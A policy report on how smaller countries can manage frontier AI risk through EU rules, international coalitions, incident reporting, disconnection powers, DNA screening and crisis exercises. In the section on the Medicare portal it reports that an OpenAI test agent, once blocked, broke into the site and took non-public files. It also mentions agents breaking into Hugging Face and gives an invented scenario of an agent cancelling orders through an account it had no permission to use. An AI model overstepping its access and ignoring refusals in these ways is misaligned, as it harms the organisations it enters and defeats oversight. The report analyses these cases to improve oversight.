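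The EU has few people to enforce its AI Act. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Britain's institute, which has no legal power over developers, has about three times as many technical staff. The EU can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes new channels for whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models to report violations.

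The other obstacle is political. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission urging it not to hold back. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". With only 36 evaluators, regulators have little choice but to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, as Touzet also recommended.

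### What the AI Act leaves to a member state

A member state shouldn't write its own duties for frontier developers, because complying with 27 sets of rules would create the kind of costs the common market is meant to prevent. But the Act leaves member states four tasks that belong in a national safety strategy.

The first is enforcement against other AI systems. The AI Office deals with general-purpose models, systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for everything else, which includes most of the specialised software in hospitals, schools and recruitment agencies. If a government gives its authority only five people, the rules will mostly go unenforced in that country.

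Member states also have to make up for a delay in the rules on high-risk AI. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. An X-ray system that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Until then, a health ministry that wants proper testing has to require it through purchasing terms or existing medical law. The Omnibus's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026.

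The AI Office depends on member states for information. It says it will monitor concerns that national regulators raise, but a regulator can raise a concern only if hospitals and companies tell it what went wrong. A strategy should name the office that collects these reports and passes them to the AI Office.

Finally, EU law doesn't help much against a model whose provider stays out of the EU market. A criminal in another country can still use such a model to attack a Finnish power company. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so its plans have to include defence against such attacks.

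### Australia's dropped guardrails

Australia considered writing its own rules. Its government began consulting on safe and responsible AI in June 2023, and in September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails. They would have applied to AI in high-risk settings, such as decisions about someone's job or health care, and to advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Developers and deployers would have had to manage risks, test systems before and after release, ensure a person could intervene, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, let them challenge the result, and keep records that outsiders could check.

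The department asked for views on three ways of doing this: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that other laws would refer to, or adopting a single AI Act. The consultation had already found existing laws inadequate for high-risk AI, so the main question was what form the new rules should take.

In May 2025 Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. It worried that AI-specific rules would hold back investment and productivity. The National AI Plan then left the guardrails out and relied on existing law.

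There was a respectable case for that choice. A medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic tools than a new AI regulator would, and, as New Zealand's ministers also argued, most existing laws already apply to AI. Australia is a small market for AI developers, so unusual conditions might have delayed products or kept them out. The EU's experience also supports caution. It wrote detailed rules for high-risk AI and then postponed them by more than a year, and a country that had copied them would have faced the same problem.

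The case against relying on existing law is that it mostly applies after harm has occurred, when, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser pointed out, it is often hard to establish who was responsible. The guardrails would have required tests beforehand. Existing regulators also mainly supervise the organisations that use AI. No Australian medicines or banking regulator is responsible for checking that a Californian developer tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks.

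Waiting for a review was therefore defensible for the half of the proposal on high-risk uses, because regulators already covered much of this area. It was harder to defend for the half on frontier models, where there was little existing law to rely on. The government in effect conceded this when it proposed binding duties for frontier companies in November 2026. The guardrails might not have prevented the intrusion that prompted the November proposal, since OpenAI develops its models in another country. But they would have given Australia a legal basis for demanding the company's test records, instead of leaving it to start drafting one.

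### The American framework of June 2026

The United States can act directly on most of the leading developers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. Thirty days of access would let testers look for much rarer faults than they could find in a week.

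The government's next steps looked much less voluntary. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

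The argument is persuasive about the companies' incentives. A company that needs a licence can't sell without permission. If a developer expects that releasing a model against the government's wishes will bring an export control order, it will wait for approval, whatever the executive order calls the arrangement. This can still amount to licensing even though the government has intervened against only a few models and most releases go ahead without a formal decision, because a licensing authority may approve nearly every application.

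The arrangement differs from ordinary licensing in ways that affect other countries. An aviation authority publishes its criteria, so an airline can tell beforehand whether its aircraft will pass, and it can appeal a refusal. By contrast, The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes the temporary limits on new models as "apparently at the sole discretion of the Oval Office". An adopter country may benefit if American officials make a developer fix a dangerous fault, but it can't know which faults they looked for and has no say if they decide to delay foreign access.

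### A method for comparing national rules

The most detailed recent attempt to compare how countries regulate advanced AI is an August 2026 framework by Prabhakar and colleagues. It describes the policies of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, and sets out 25 criteria for judging them. It leaves the full scoring to later work, so it includes no ranking and no scores for advanced AI.

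The method is still useful. An evaluator picks a cutoff date and lists every official document in force or adopted by then, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance. This prevents a government from being judged on its best document alone, and it suits countries like Britain and Australia, whose policies are spread over many announcements. The evaluator then scores each detailed question from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision) and cites the passage that justifies the score. If documents are missing or nobody can translate them reliably, the question gets no score, because a failed search doesn't prove that a rule is absent.

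The criteria fall into five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and social and economic benefits. Each normally counts for 20% of the total. The safety category covers standards, independent testing, the power to pause or withdraw a system, access controls and containment, and long-term resilience. It applies to advanced models whether or not a government calls them "frontier" or "general-purpose".

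That weighting could mislead a reader who looks only at the overall score. A country with a 5 in four categories and a 1 for safety would average 4.2 out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore tell readers to start with the category results, and allow researchers studying advanced AI to use other weights if they declare them beforehand and also report the standard result.

The framework's few example scores all concern legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 because they are binding laws, while Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would get a 2 because it is guidance. The lower score doesn't mean that Singapore's companies behave worse, since detailed guidance can be clearer than a vague statute. A small country could also get a 5 by copying the EU's law word for word, even if it had nobody able to examine a model. The framework would record that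 weakness under institutional capacity, but it assesses capacity only on paper and doesn't cover whether developers follow the rules.

### The Call for Control and the UK–Canada partnership

Countries with little leverage alone have begun to act together. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want AI to remain under human "direction, oversight and control", and they make three requests:

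1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution, which could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

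The 22 original signatories are the president and prime minister of Finland, leaders or ministers of Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Sweden and New Zealand were not among them. Other leaders can still sign.

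Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no capability thresholds. The signatories also ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only governments can require it. They could do so at home, and the EU has gone some way towards this, but neither Canada's national strategy nor Germany's new institute includes the power to require a test. The simplest way to judge the Call will be to count how many signatories change their own laws.

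Britain has not signed, although it has one of the strongest testing institutes in the world. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, wanted the government to sign. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he attributes its reluctance partly to Britain's special access to American models, which gives it a reason to stay aligned with Washington. If he is right, relying on voluntary access can make a government less willing to support international rules.

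Britain has been more willing to work with individual allies. In October 2026 it renewed a 2024 partnership on AI safety with Canada, which had signed the Call. Under the joint text, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer published it, the two governments will develop compatible security standards and look for areas where common international standards are possible. They will also share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on domestic resilience. Their technical staff will regularly discuss what frontier models can do and how to test them, and the two countries may swap staff or coordinate evaluations.

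None of this binds a developer, and the published text gives no budget or deadlines. It does offer a secure way to pass on secret findings, which is difficult in a wider network. Australia and New Zealand also belong to the Five Eyes and could ask for similar terms. Kenya and Singapore can't use that channel, although both signed the Call.

### Leverage without the United States and China

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people can direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.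 Burnham has also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. The American position is discouraging. Trump wrote in a social media post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes British plans for something like a "coalition of the willing", which would still need American and Chinese approval to achieve its aim.

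How much such a coalition could do alone depends on its aims, but it has a good chance of getting information about models that companies sell to its members. The EU and the other countries on the Call's list together have more than 700 million people, and few developers would give up that many potential customers to avoid sharing test results. Common standards would also keep the cost of complying low, and several developers already say they want more oversight.

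The coalition has much less influence over models that aren't yet for sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer was involved, and conditions on sales are hard to apply to work inside a laboratory. A developer could also use its best model only for its own research. To find out what happens inside the company, the coalition needs help from the company or its host government.

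A coalition without the two leading powers can't impose a slowdown or a limit on capability. If it tried to by closing its markets, its own businesses would lose the models while development continued in California and China. It has stronger leverage through chipmaking equipment, because the Netherlands, which signed the Call, is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced AI chips. But withholding those machines would damage the whole computer industry, including in the coalition's own countries, and would invite retaliation from Washington, which could cut off access to American models again.

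The United States and China may reach an agreement on their own. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. An agreement could reduce the gravest risks for everyone, but it might leave out what adopters care about most, such as access to test results and notice before a model is withdrawn.

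Adopters can prepare for a time when the two powers are more willing to agree on global rules. In a March paper, Chatham House (2026) argued that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. The paper cites the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. Relying on a disaster is a poor plan, particularly when the harm could be irreversible. But governments negotiate badly in a hurry, and a coalition that had already tried out common tests, incident reports and a way to verify them would have something workable to offer. A small country can contribute by accepting the EU's documents as proof of compliance, adding the same requirements to its purchasing contracts, and reporting its own incidents in the common format.

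## Protecting essential services and responding to incidents

Rules for developers work only if companies and governments abroad cooperate, but resilience depends on them much less. A hospital that can run for three days on paper records is better protected whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or one that anybody can download. A health ministry can make its hospitals practise this without foreign permission.

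A country still needs some outside help, because its hospitals run foreign software that they can't repair themselves, but it doesn't need the best AI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". The department expected AI to cut the time an attack takes from days to hours, and advised agencies to fix the basic security measures they had long neglected. This advice is useful for any government that can't access a model such as Mythos, as Germany at first could not.

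Two events in 2026 tested how prepared governments were. An AI agent broke into a government website without anyone intending it, and researchers using AI found serious flaws in software that runs a large share of the world's websites.

### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When it was blocked from some of the data, it got in anyway and retrieved both public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes what happened next.

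OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips. Staff found the email in a daily check the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, at 5:26 p.m. that day and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email. The government told the public on 24 September.

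The harm was small, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company also identified activity on other Australian government sites, but that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described those visits as "entirely normal".

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took 54 days to record what its agent had done and another 29 to tell Australia, and Services Australia spent the last five reading, checking and escalating OpenAI's email. A law requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about 26 days. Most of the delay came before anyone knew about the intrusion, so faster reporting would have helped less than OpenAI monitoring its agents better and the government monitoring its websites better. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian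 government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

Services Australia treated the email as a report of an ordinary, low-impact software weakness, which was reasonable as far as patients' data was concerned. But an AI agent had also ignored a refusal, and nobody had told the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier systems, when a minister's aide asked about it. Services Australia's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem and could contact the institute the following week.

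In 2024 Australia's national audit office, ANAO, found that Services Australia had a plan for responding to cyber incidents but no timeline for escalating them, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*. ANAO made ten recommendations on managing cyber incidents, and the agency agreed to all of them.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the government's response. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties, escalation, AI companies' obligations, penalties and the security of government networks. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*.

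The review's recommendations are more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes several of them, shows that the review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reports with a deadline. The review also asked officials to explore legal protection for companies that report promptly, and a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Any reporting duty will have to wait for the bill the government plans to introduce in 2027.

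The government did not publish the review's findings. Much of what the public knows about those nine days comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled on 23 November at a senator's request. Health agencies in other countries could have learned a lot from the findings, because they could receive a similar email at any time.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites. In mid-August, researchers at the AI company Calif and Google's security firm Wiz used AI to find flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. The PHP Foundation planned to release a fix on Thursday 22 October. Two days before that, Calif accidentally published a video demonstrating an attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes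 government websites offline*, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day.

Cyprus Mail's *Millions of hacking attempts trigger global cybersecurity alert* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. Many of these attempts were probably automated and failed.

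Governments in Europe and elsewhere took websites offline as a precaution. Japan's finance ministry suspended some of its online services. South Korea raised its alert level, called an emergency meeting of its National Security Office and sent guidance to about 28,000 companies with a registered security chief. The country's internet security agency published its advice at around 11 p.m. in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *PHP security flaws alarm Korean government, companies* (2026). That was 10 a.m. on the American east coast, when the PHP Foundation released the fix. Few agencies could respond this quickly without night staff and a ready contact list.

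Malaysia, an adopter country with far less money, also responded sensibly, and it didn't need any influence over an AI developer to do so. As *NACSA Urges Local Organisations To Immediately Patch Internet-Facing PHP Systems* describes, its cybersecurity agency told organisations which versions to install, and its computer emergency team recommended taking systems offline if organisations couldn't fix them immediately.

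The United States gave its civilian agencies until 29 October to install the fix, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. The deadline was eight days after the fix was released, although the National Security Agency had already told organisations to update immediately or disconnect.

Many organisations didn't know whether they were exposed, because PHP is often hidden inside other products. Others ran versions that the PHP project no longer supported. International Business Times UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* cites a scan that found roughly 884,000 such machines connected to the internet. Small companies often had nobody to install the fix, and one company's weakness could affect others on the same server. South Korea's guidance went first to companies with a security chief, which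 were the most likely to have heard already.

Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister, argued that inspecting systems by hand and fixing them days later no longer works, and that organisations need to block vulnerable machines automatically. He is probably right about most websites, but in a hospital an automatic block could cut off a system patients need, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which systems it can do without.

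### An incident system, step by step

A government needs an incident reporting system to find out what is going wrong, respond quickly and spot early signs of something worse. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed roughly these three purposes in 2024, when it warned that Britain had no effective way to collect reports of AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices designers must make, including who reports and to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards.

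California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it far from clear that the Hugging Face break-in qualified. If lawyers have to argue about a case like that, the definition is too vague for a hospital manager to apply during an incident.

A clearer definition of an incident would be any case in which an AI system contributes to serious harm, interrupts an essential service, or enters or changes another organisation's systems without permission. A near miss is a case that could have ended this way but didn't, because of luck or because somebody stopped it. Under this definition the Medicare intrusion was an incident even though no patient suffered. If one unauthorised intrusion in 50 does serious damage, a country that records only the damaging ones will miss 49 of every 50 warnings.

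Developers, organisations that use AI and operators of essential services should all be required to report incidents, because any of them may be the only one that knows about an incident. Services Australia, for example, couldn't have reported an intrusion it hadn't noticed. Users, researchers and employees also need a way to report voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the EU's draft guidelines on serious incidents for giving them no structured way to do so.

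An adopter country will have trouble enforcing a duty on a foreign developer, but it can write one into public contracts. In August, more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a voluntary system in which participants would disclose certain mishaps with AI agents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). That would help investigators, but only with companies that take part.

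Incident reports should go to one office that can be reached by phone day and night. In most countries, the existing cybersecurity agency is the obvious choice. The office must pass each AI report to the safety institute or its local equivalent at once, because people who handle ordinary cyberattacks all day may not see what is unusual about it. The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity in a year, or about 12 a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*. At that volume, staff could miss one unusual email.

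A sensible rule would require organisations to report incidents by phone within an hour if lives or an essential service are at risk, send a short notice within 24 hours for other incidents, and provide a written report after 72 hours. Near misses can wait for a monthly summary. Australia already requires companies to report ransomware payments within 72 hours, as Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* notes. These deadlines should run from when somebody has good reason to suspect an incident. If they run from confirmation, an organisation can delay its report by checking slowly.

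When an incident is investigated, the cybersecurity agency can examine the networks and the safety institute can examine the model, with one of them in charge. Investigators need the developer's records, which the developer is more likely to share if they can't be used against it. Australia already limits how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks, and the rapid review suggested similar limits for AI.

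Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability, because fines are too small to matter to them. A government could combine this with protection for companies that report incidents on time, as long as the protection doesn't cover reckless conduct that a report reveals. It could reserve its harshest penalties for companies that hide incidents.

**Who can disconnect a system.** Each organisation should name a person on every shift who may switch off an AI system without asking the board. A national official also needs the legal power to order a disconnection when several organisations are affected. Let p be the chance that the system is doing serious harm, L the harm per hour if it is, and C the cost per hour of working without it. Switching it off is worthwhile when p × L > C, or

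p > C / L

Good backups let staff switch off a suspect system on much weaker evidence, which is usually all they have in the first hour. Suppose a faulty system would do $100,000 of harm an hour. If staff have practised a backup procedure and working without the system costs $5,000 an hour, they should switch it off once they think there is more than a 5% chance that it is faulty. Without a backup, the cost might be $60,000 an hour, and they would have to be more than 60% sure.

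The office should publish a short account of each serious incident by a fixed date, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Australia's government published an account of an ordinary cyberattack, in which hackers stole data on about 12.9 million people from the prescription service MediSecure. The National Office of Cyber Security's *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident Evaluation Report* (2025) came out about a year and a half after the breach became public. That would be too slow for an AI incident, because the model involved may no longer be in use by then.

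### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose seven hospital groups in a small country order medicines through the same AI agent, built on a foreign model. At 1:40 a.m. on a Saturday, a pharmacist notices that the morning's insulin delivery has disappeared from the schedule. The wholesaler's night staff tell her that another hospital group's agent cancelled it, using an account it had no permission to use.

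| Time since discovery | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The other group suspends its agent and orders by phone from a printed list | That group's duty manager |
| 1 hour | The manager calls the national incident line | The duty manager |
| 1.5 hours | The incident office rates the case as serious and alerts the cybersecurity agency, the health ministry and the AI safety team together | The office's duty officer |
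| 3 hours | The other six groups check their orders, and two find unexplained cancellations | The health ministry |
| 4 hours | All seven groups must suspend the agent for 24 hours | The official with power to disconnect |
| 6 hours | The developer agrees to preserve its records and look for cases abroad | The incident office |
| 9 hours | The public learns what happened and that pharmacies have enough insulin | The health minister |
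| 28 hours | The suspension continues for another day, because nobody has found the fault | The official with power to disconnect |
| 72 hours | The hospital group, the wholesaler and the developer send written reports | Each organisation |
| 30 days | Investigators tell hospitals and foreign partners what they know so far | The lead investigator |
| 90 days | The incident office publishes its account | The head of the office |

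When the manager switches off the agent, she doesn't know whether it has malfunctioned or a criminal has taken it over, but the first step is the same in both cases. The duty officer can also rate the incident as serious without knowing the cause. The agent has entered another organisation's system and interrupted the supply of a medicine, and either act alone would justify that rating.

The official's hardest decision comes at the fourth hour, because one hospital group has let its backup procedure lapse and can't place orders by phone. The official could let the group keep using the agent if a pharmacist approves every order. This would be slower than letting the agent order on its own, but safer than placing no orders. After the incident, the health ministry should make the group practise its backup procedure.

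The order might also prove unnecessary. If working without the agent costs each group $5,000 an hour, a 24-hour suspension costs the seven groups $840,000. An official who expects to lose her job over a false alarm of that size will wait for more evidence. The law should therefore protect officials whose decisions were reasonable at the time. The 24-hour limit means that somebody has to justify each extension.

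In this example, the AI safety team hears about the problem after an hour and a half, whereas Australia's institute waited nine days. The team hears sooner because a duty officer has a list of people to call, an arrangement any country can afford.

### Britain's measures of October 2026

In a speech on 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, warned that a major cyberattack on Britain like the Australian breach was "likely, if not inevitable" and announced several measures to prepare for one.

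The most advanced of these is the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which reprints the government's announcement, reports that two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service had also cut the average time for fixing known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Even eight days can be too long, since attackers needed only hours to exploit the PHP flaws that became public nine days after the speech. The government will also have to find emergency fixes for the worst flaws and be ready to disconnect systems that it can't fix in time.

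A government can search its own systems for weaknesses without new laws, though it needs a capable model. The Trump administration had blocked British testers' access to unreleased American models for a time, and they had only just regained it. A country without such access can still use models on the market, and ordinary security tools will find many of the same weaknesses.

Narayan also asked the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the department for digital affairs to develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Security minister Dan Jarvis will lead a programme against cyberattacks across government, and a National Cyber Action Plan is due "soon".

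The legal measures are less certain. The government is considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she called incident reporting "the most modest measure on the table" and noted that even this was only being considered.

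Polo also feared that the duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. The Medicare case supports her concern, since only the developer knew about that intrusion for about four weeks. Her criticism remains accurate on legal duties, but it is less fair to the search for weaknesses, which was already under way and received more money in the Budget later that month.

The bill was still in the House of Lords in October, so these duties were not yet law and could still change. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government had proposed 64 amendments and Lord Holmes another 48. Lord Tarassenko wanted to add provisions on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Lord Birt complained that the bill covered only 12 infrastructure sectors and proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding more, but the government rejected a single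 regulator.

A single regulator would give managers who are unsure where to report an incident one number to call, but it would know less about hospitals than a health regulator does. A shared incident line would provide most of the benefit of a single regulator without reorganizing the existing ones.

### Preventing biological misuse

According to The Straits Times, the October package also set aside £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will help Britain spot biological threats and track their spread. That is roughly £1.40 per person, so a country of five million spending at the same rate would have about £7 million. Such a country would probably do better to pay for disease surveillance in hospitals and sewage, and share the results with a larger laboratory abroad, than to build its own.

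Detection limits the damage after a pathogen has appeared, but to prevent an attack, a government has to make dangerous materials harder to get, whatever people can learn from AI models. An attacker who lacks a pathogen may try to make one from synthetic DNA, which biologists routinely order from companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a legitimate purpose. If either check raises doubts, a specialist reviews the order before the company makes the DNA.

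Screening takes little staff time relative to the harm it could prevent. Suppose a country's laboratories place 100,000 orders a year and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. At two hours each, the 1,000 reviews would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one specialist's working year. The delay will annoy researchers with good reasons to study dangerous diseases, so companies should be able to approve known laboratories in advance.

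The main weakness is that a customer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't check. A government can reduce this risk at home by requiring domestic suppliers to screen and publicly funded laboratories to buy only from companies that do. It can apply the same condition to imports, though customs officers can't inspect every small package. Suppliers should also have to report suspicious orders to one office, because a customer refused by three companies is more worrying than one refused by a single company.

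Countries gain most from screening when their neighbours do it too, so no country can build this part of resilience entirely alone. But a small country with few or no DNA suppliers can adopt the purchasing rule without waiting for an international agreement.

### Crisis plans and exercises

Most countries have emergency plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. A serious AI incident could at first look like any or several of these, and ministries may lose hours deciding whose plan applies. Australia's National AI Plan promised only to consider how such an incident would fit into the general crisis framework.

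Good Ancestors, the Australian policy group that campaigned for a safety institute, has proposed naming AI crises in Australian law. Somebody would then have to prepare for them, and ministers would know which emergency powers they could use. Sceptics can reply that existing powers already cover the effects of such a crisis, because a hospital without electricity needs the same generators whatever caused the blackout.

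That is true of generators, but finding the cause may require different people. If an AI agent is still making changes to the grid, someone has to contact the developer and find every other operator that uses the same model. A legal definition would be most useful if it gave one official the power to do that. It wouldn't have helped in the Medicare case, which Services Australia rated as low impact and nobody would have declared a crisis. So a country also needs the ordinary incident system to catch events before they become emergencies.

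Canada held a scenarios workshop on AI and national security in February 2026. Such workshops are a cheap way to find risks that no ministry has considered, because officials from different fields discuss events that haven't happened yet. An exercise is more demanding, because participants have to make the phone calls, find the backup equipment and take decisions within a set time. The organisers therefore learn whether a plan works as well as whether it is sensible.

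A small country could begin with a one-day exercise based on a real event, such as the sudden loss of two Anthropic models in June 2026. In the morning, the organisers tell a hospital, a bank and a power company that a model they rely on has stopped working. Two hours later, they add a false report that an attack caused the failure. In the afternoon the model returns, and each organisation has to decide whether it is safe to reconnect. The organisers should let staff use the backup procedures on real but low-risk work, because an untested procedure may depend on something that doesn't work, such as a broken printer.

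A later exercise should start without warning. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia before dawn on a Thursday, and the agency's security team did not start validating it until the following Monday. The organisers could send a similar message to a public mailbox at night, just before a long weekend, and record when it reaches someone with the authority to switch a system off.

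## Who is in charge, what it costs and how to measure it

How a government settles disagreements about AI will depend largely on who runs its safety strategy. For example, a ministry that wants every hospital to use an AI agent will eventually disagree with the officials who want each hospital to practise working without one.

### Three possible owners

The industry or digital ministry is the obvious candidate to lead the strategy because it knows the companies, has technical staff and often already houses the safety institute, as in Australia and Canada. But it will favour measures that companies welcome, such as standards and certificates, and tend to neglect backup plans that bring in no investment.

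AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), a non-profit, has proposed two ways around this problem. Its *Governing AI* (2023) called for an expert team in the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister. The team would follow developments in AI, brief the country's leaders, deal with the provinces and coordinate federal work. AIGS argued that the innovation ministry and other departments had neither the incentives nor the mandate to balance all the issues. Its *Governing AI* (2024) proposed a full Ministry of AI, with its own voice in cabinet and the AI regulators inside it, so that the innovation ministry would no longer both promote and regulate AI.

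Canada has had an AI minister, Evan Solomon, since May 2025, and AIGS Canada's *Our Work* counts the top recommendation of both papers as adopted. That seems generous, because Solomon is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation and is also responsible for a regional economic development agency, while the safety institute is still in the innovation ministry. A minister who has to both promote AI and make it safe settles conflicts between the two goals in his own office, and the rest of the cabinet may never hear about them.

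Security agencies have staff with security clearances, contacts abroad and people on duty at night. They will take hostile states and criminals seriously, but may neglect accidents and will tell the public little. They also want to use AI themselves, so putting them in charge of the safety strategy wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called AI an urgent innovation priority for the armed forces and security agencies.

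A department at the centre of government can give instructions to all the others. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this as his reason for creating the Office of AI in his own department in July 2026. He said in a speech that AI affects every minister's work and that the government had until then dealt with it issue by issue. In the same speech, he mentioned ten ministers with a part in AI policy.

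But the Office of AI isn't neutral either. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has asked it both to design the new AI standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia", which is a task for an investment agency. The Office had been open for almost two months when OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion, yet the AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it for another nine days. A central office improves coordination only if there are also written rules about who must notify whom.

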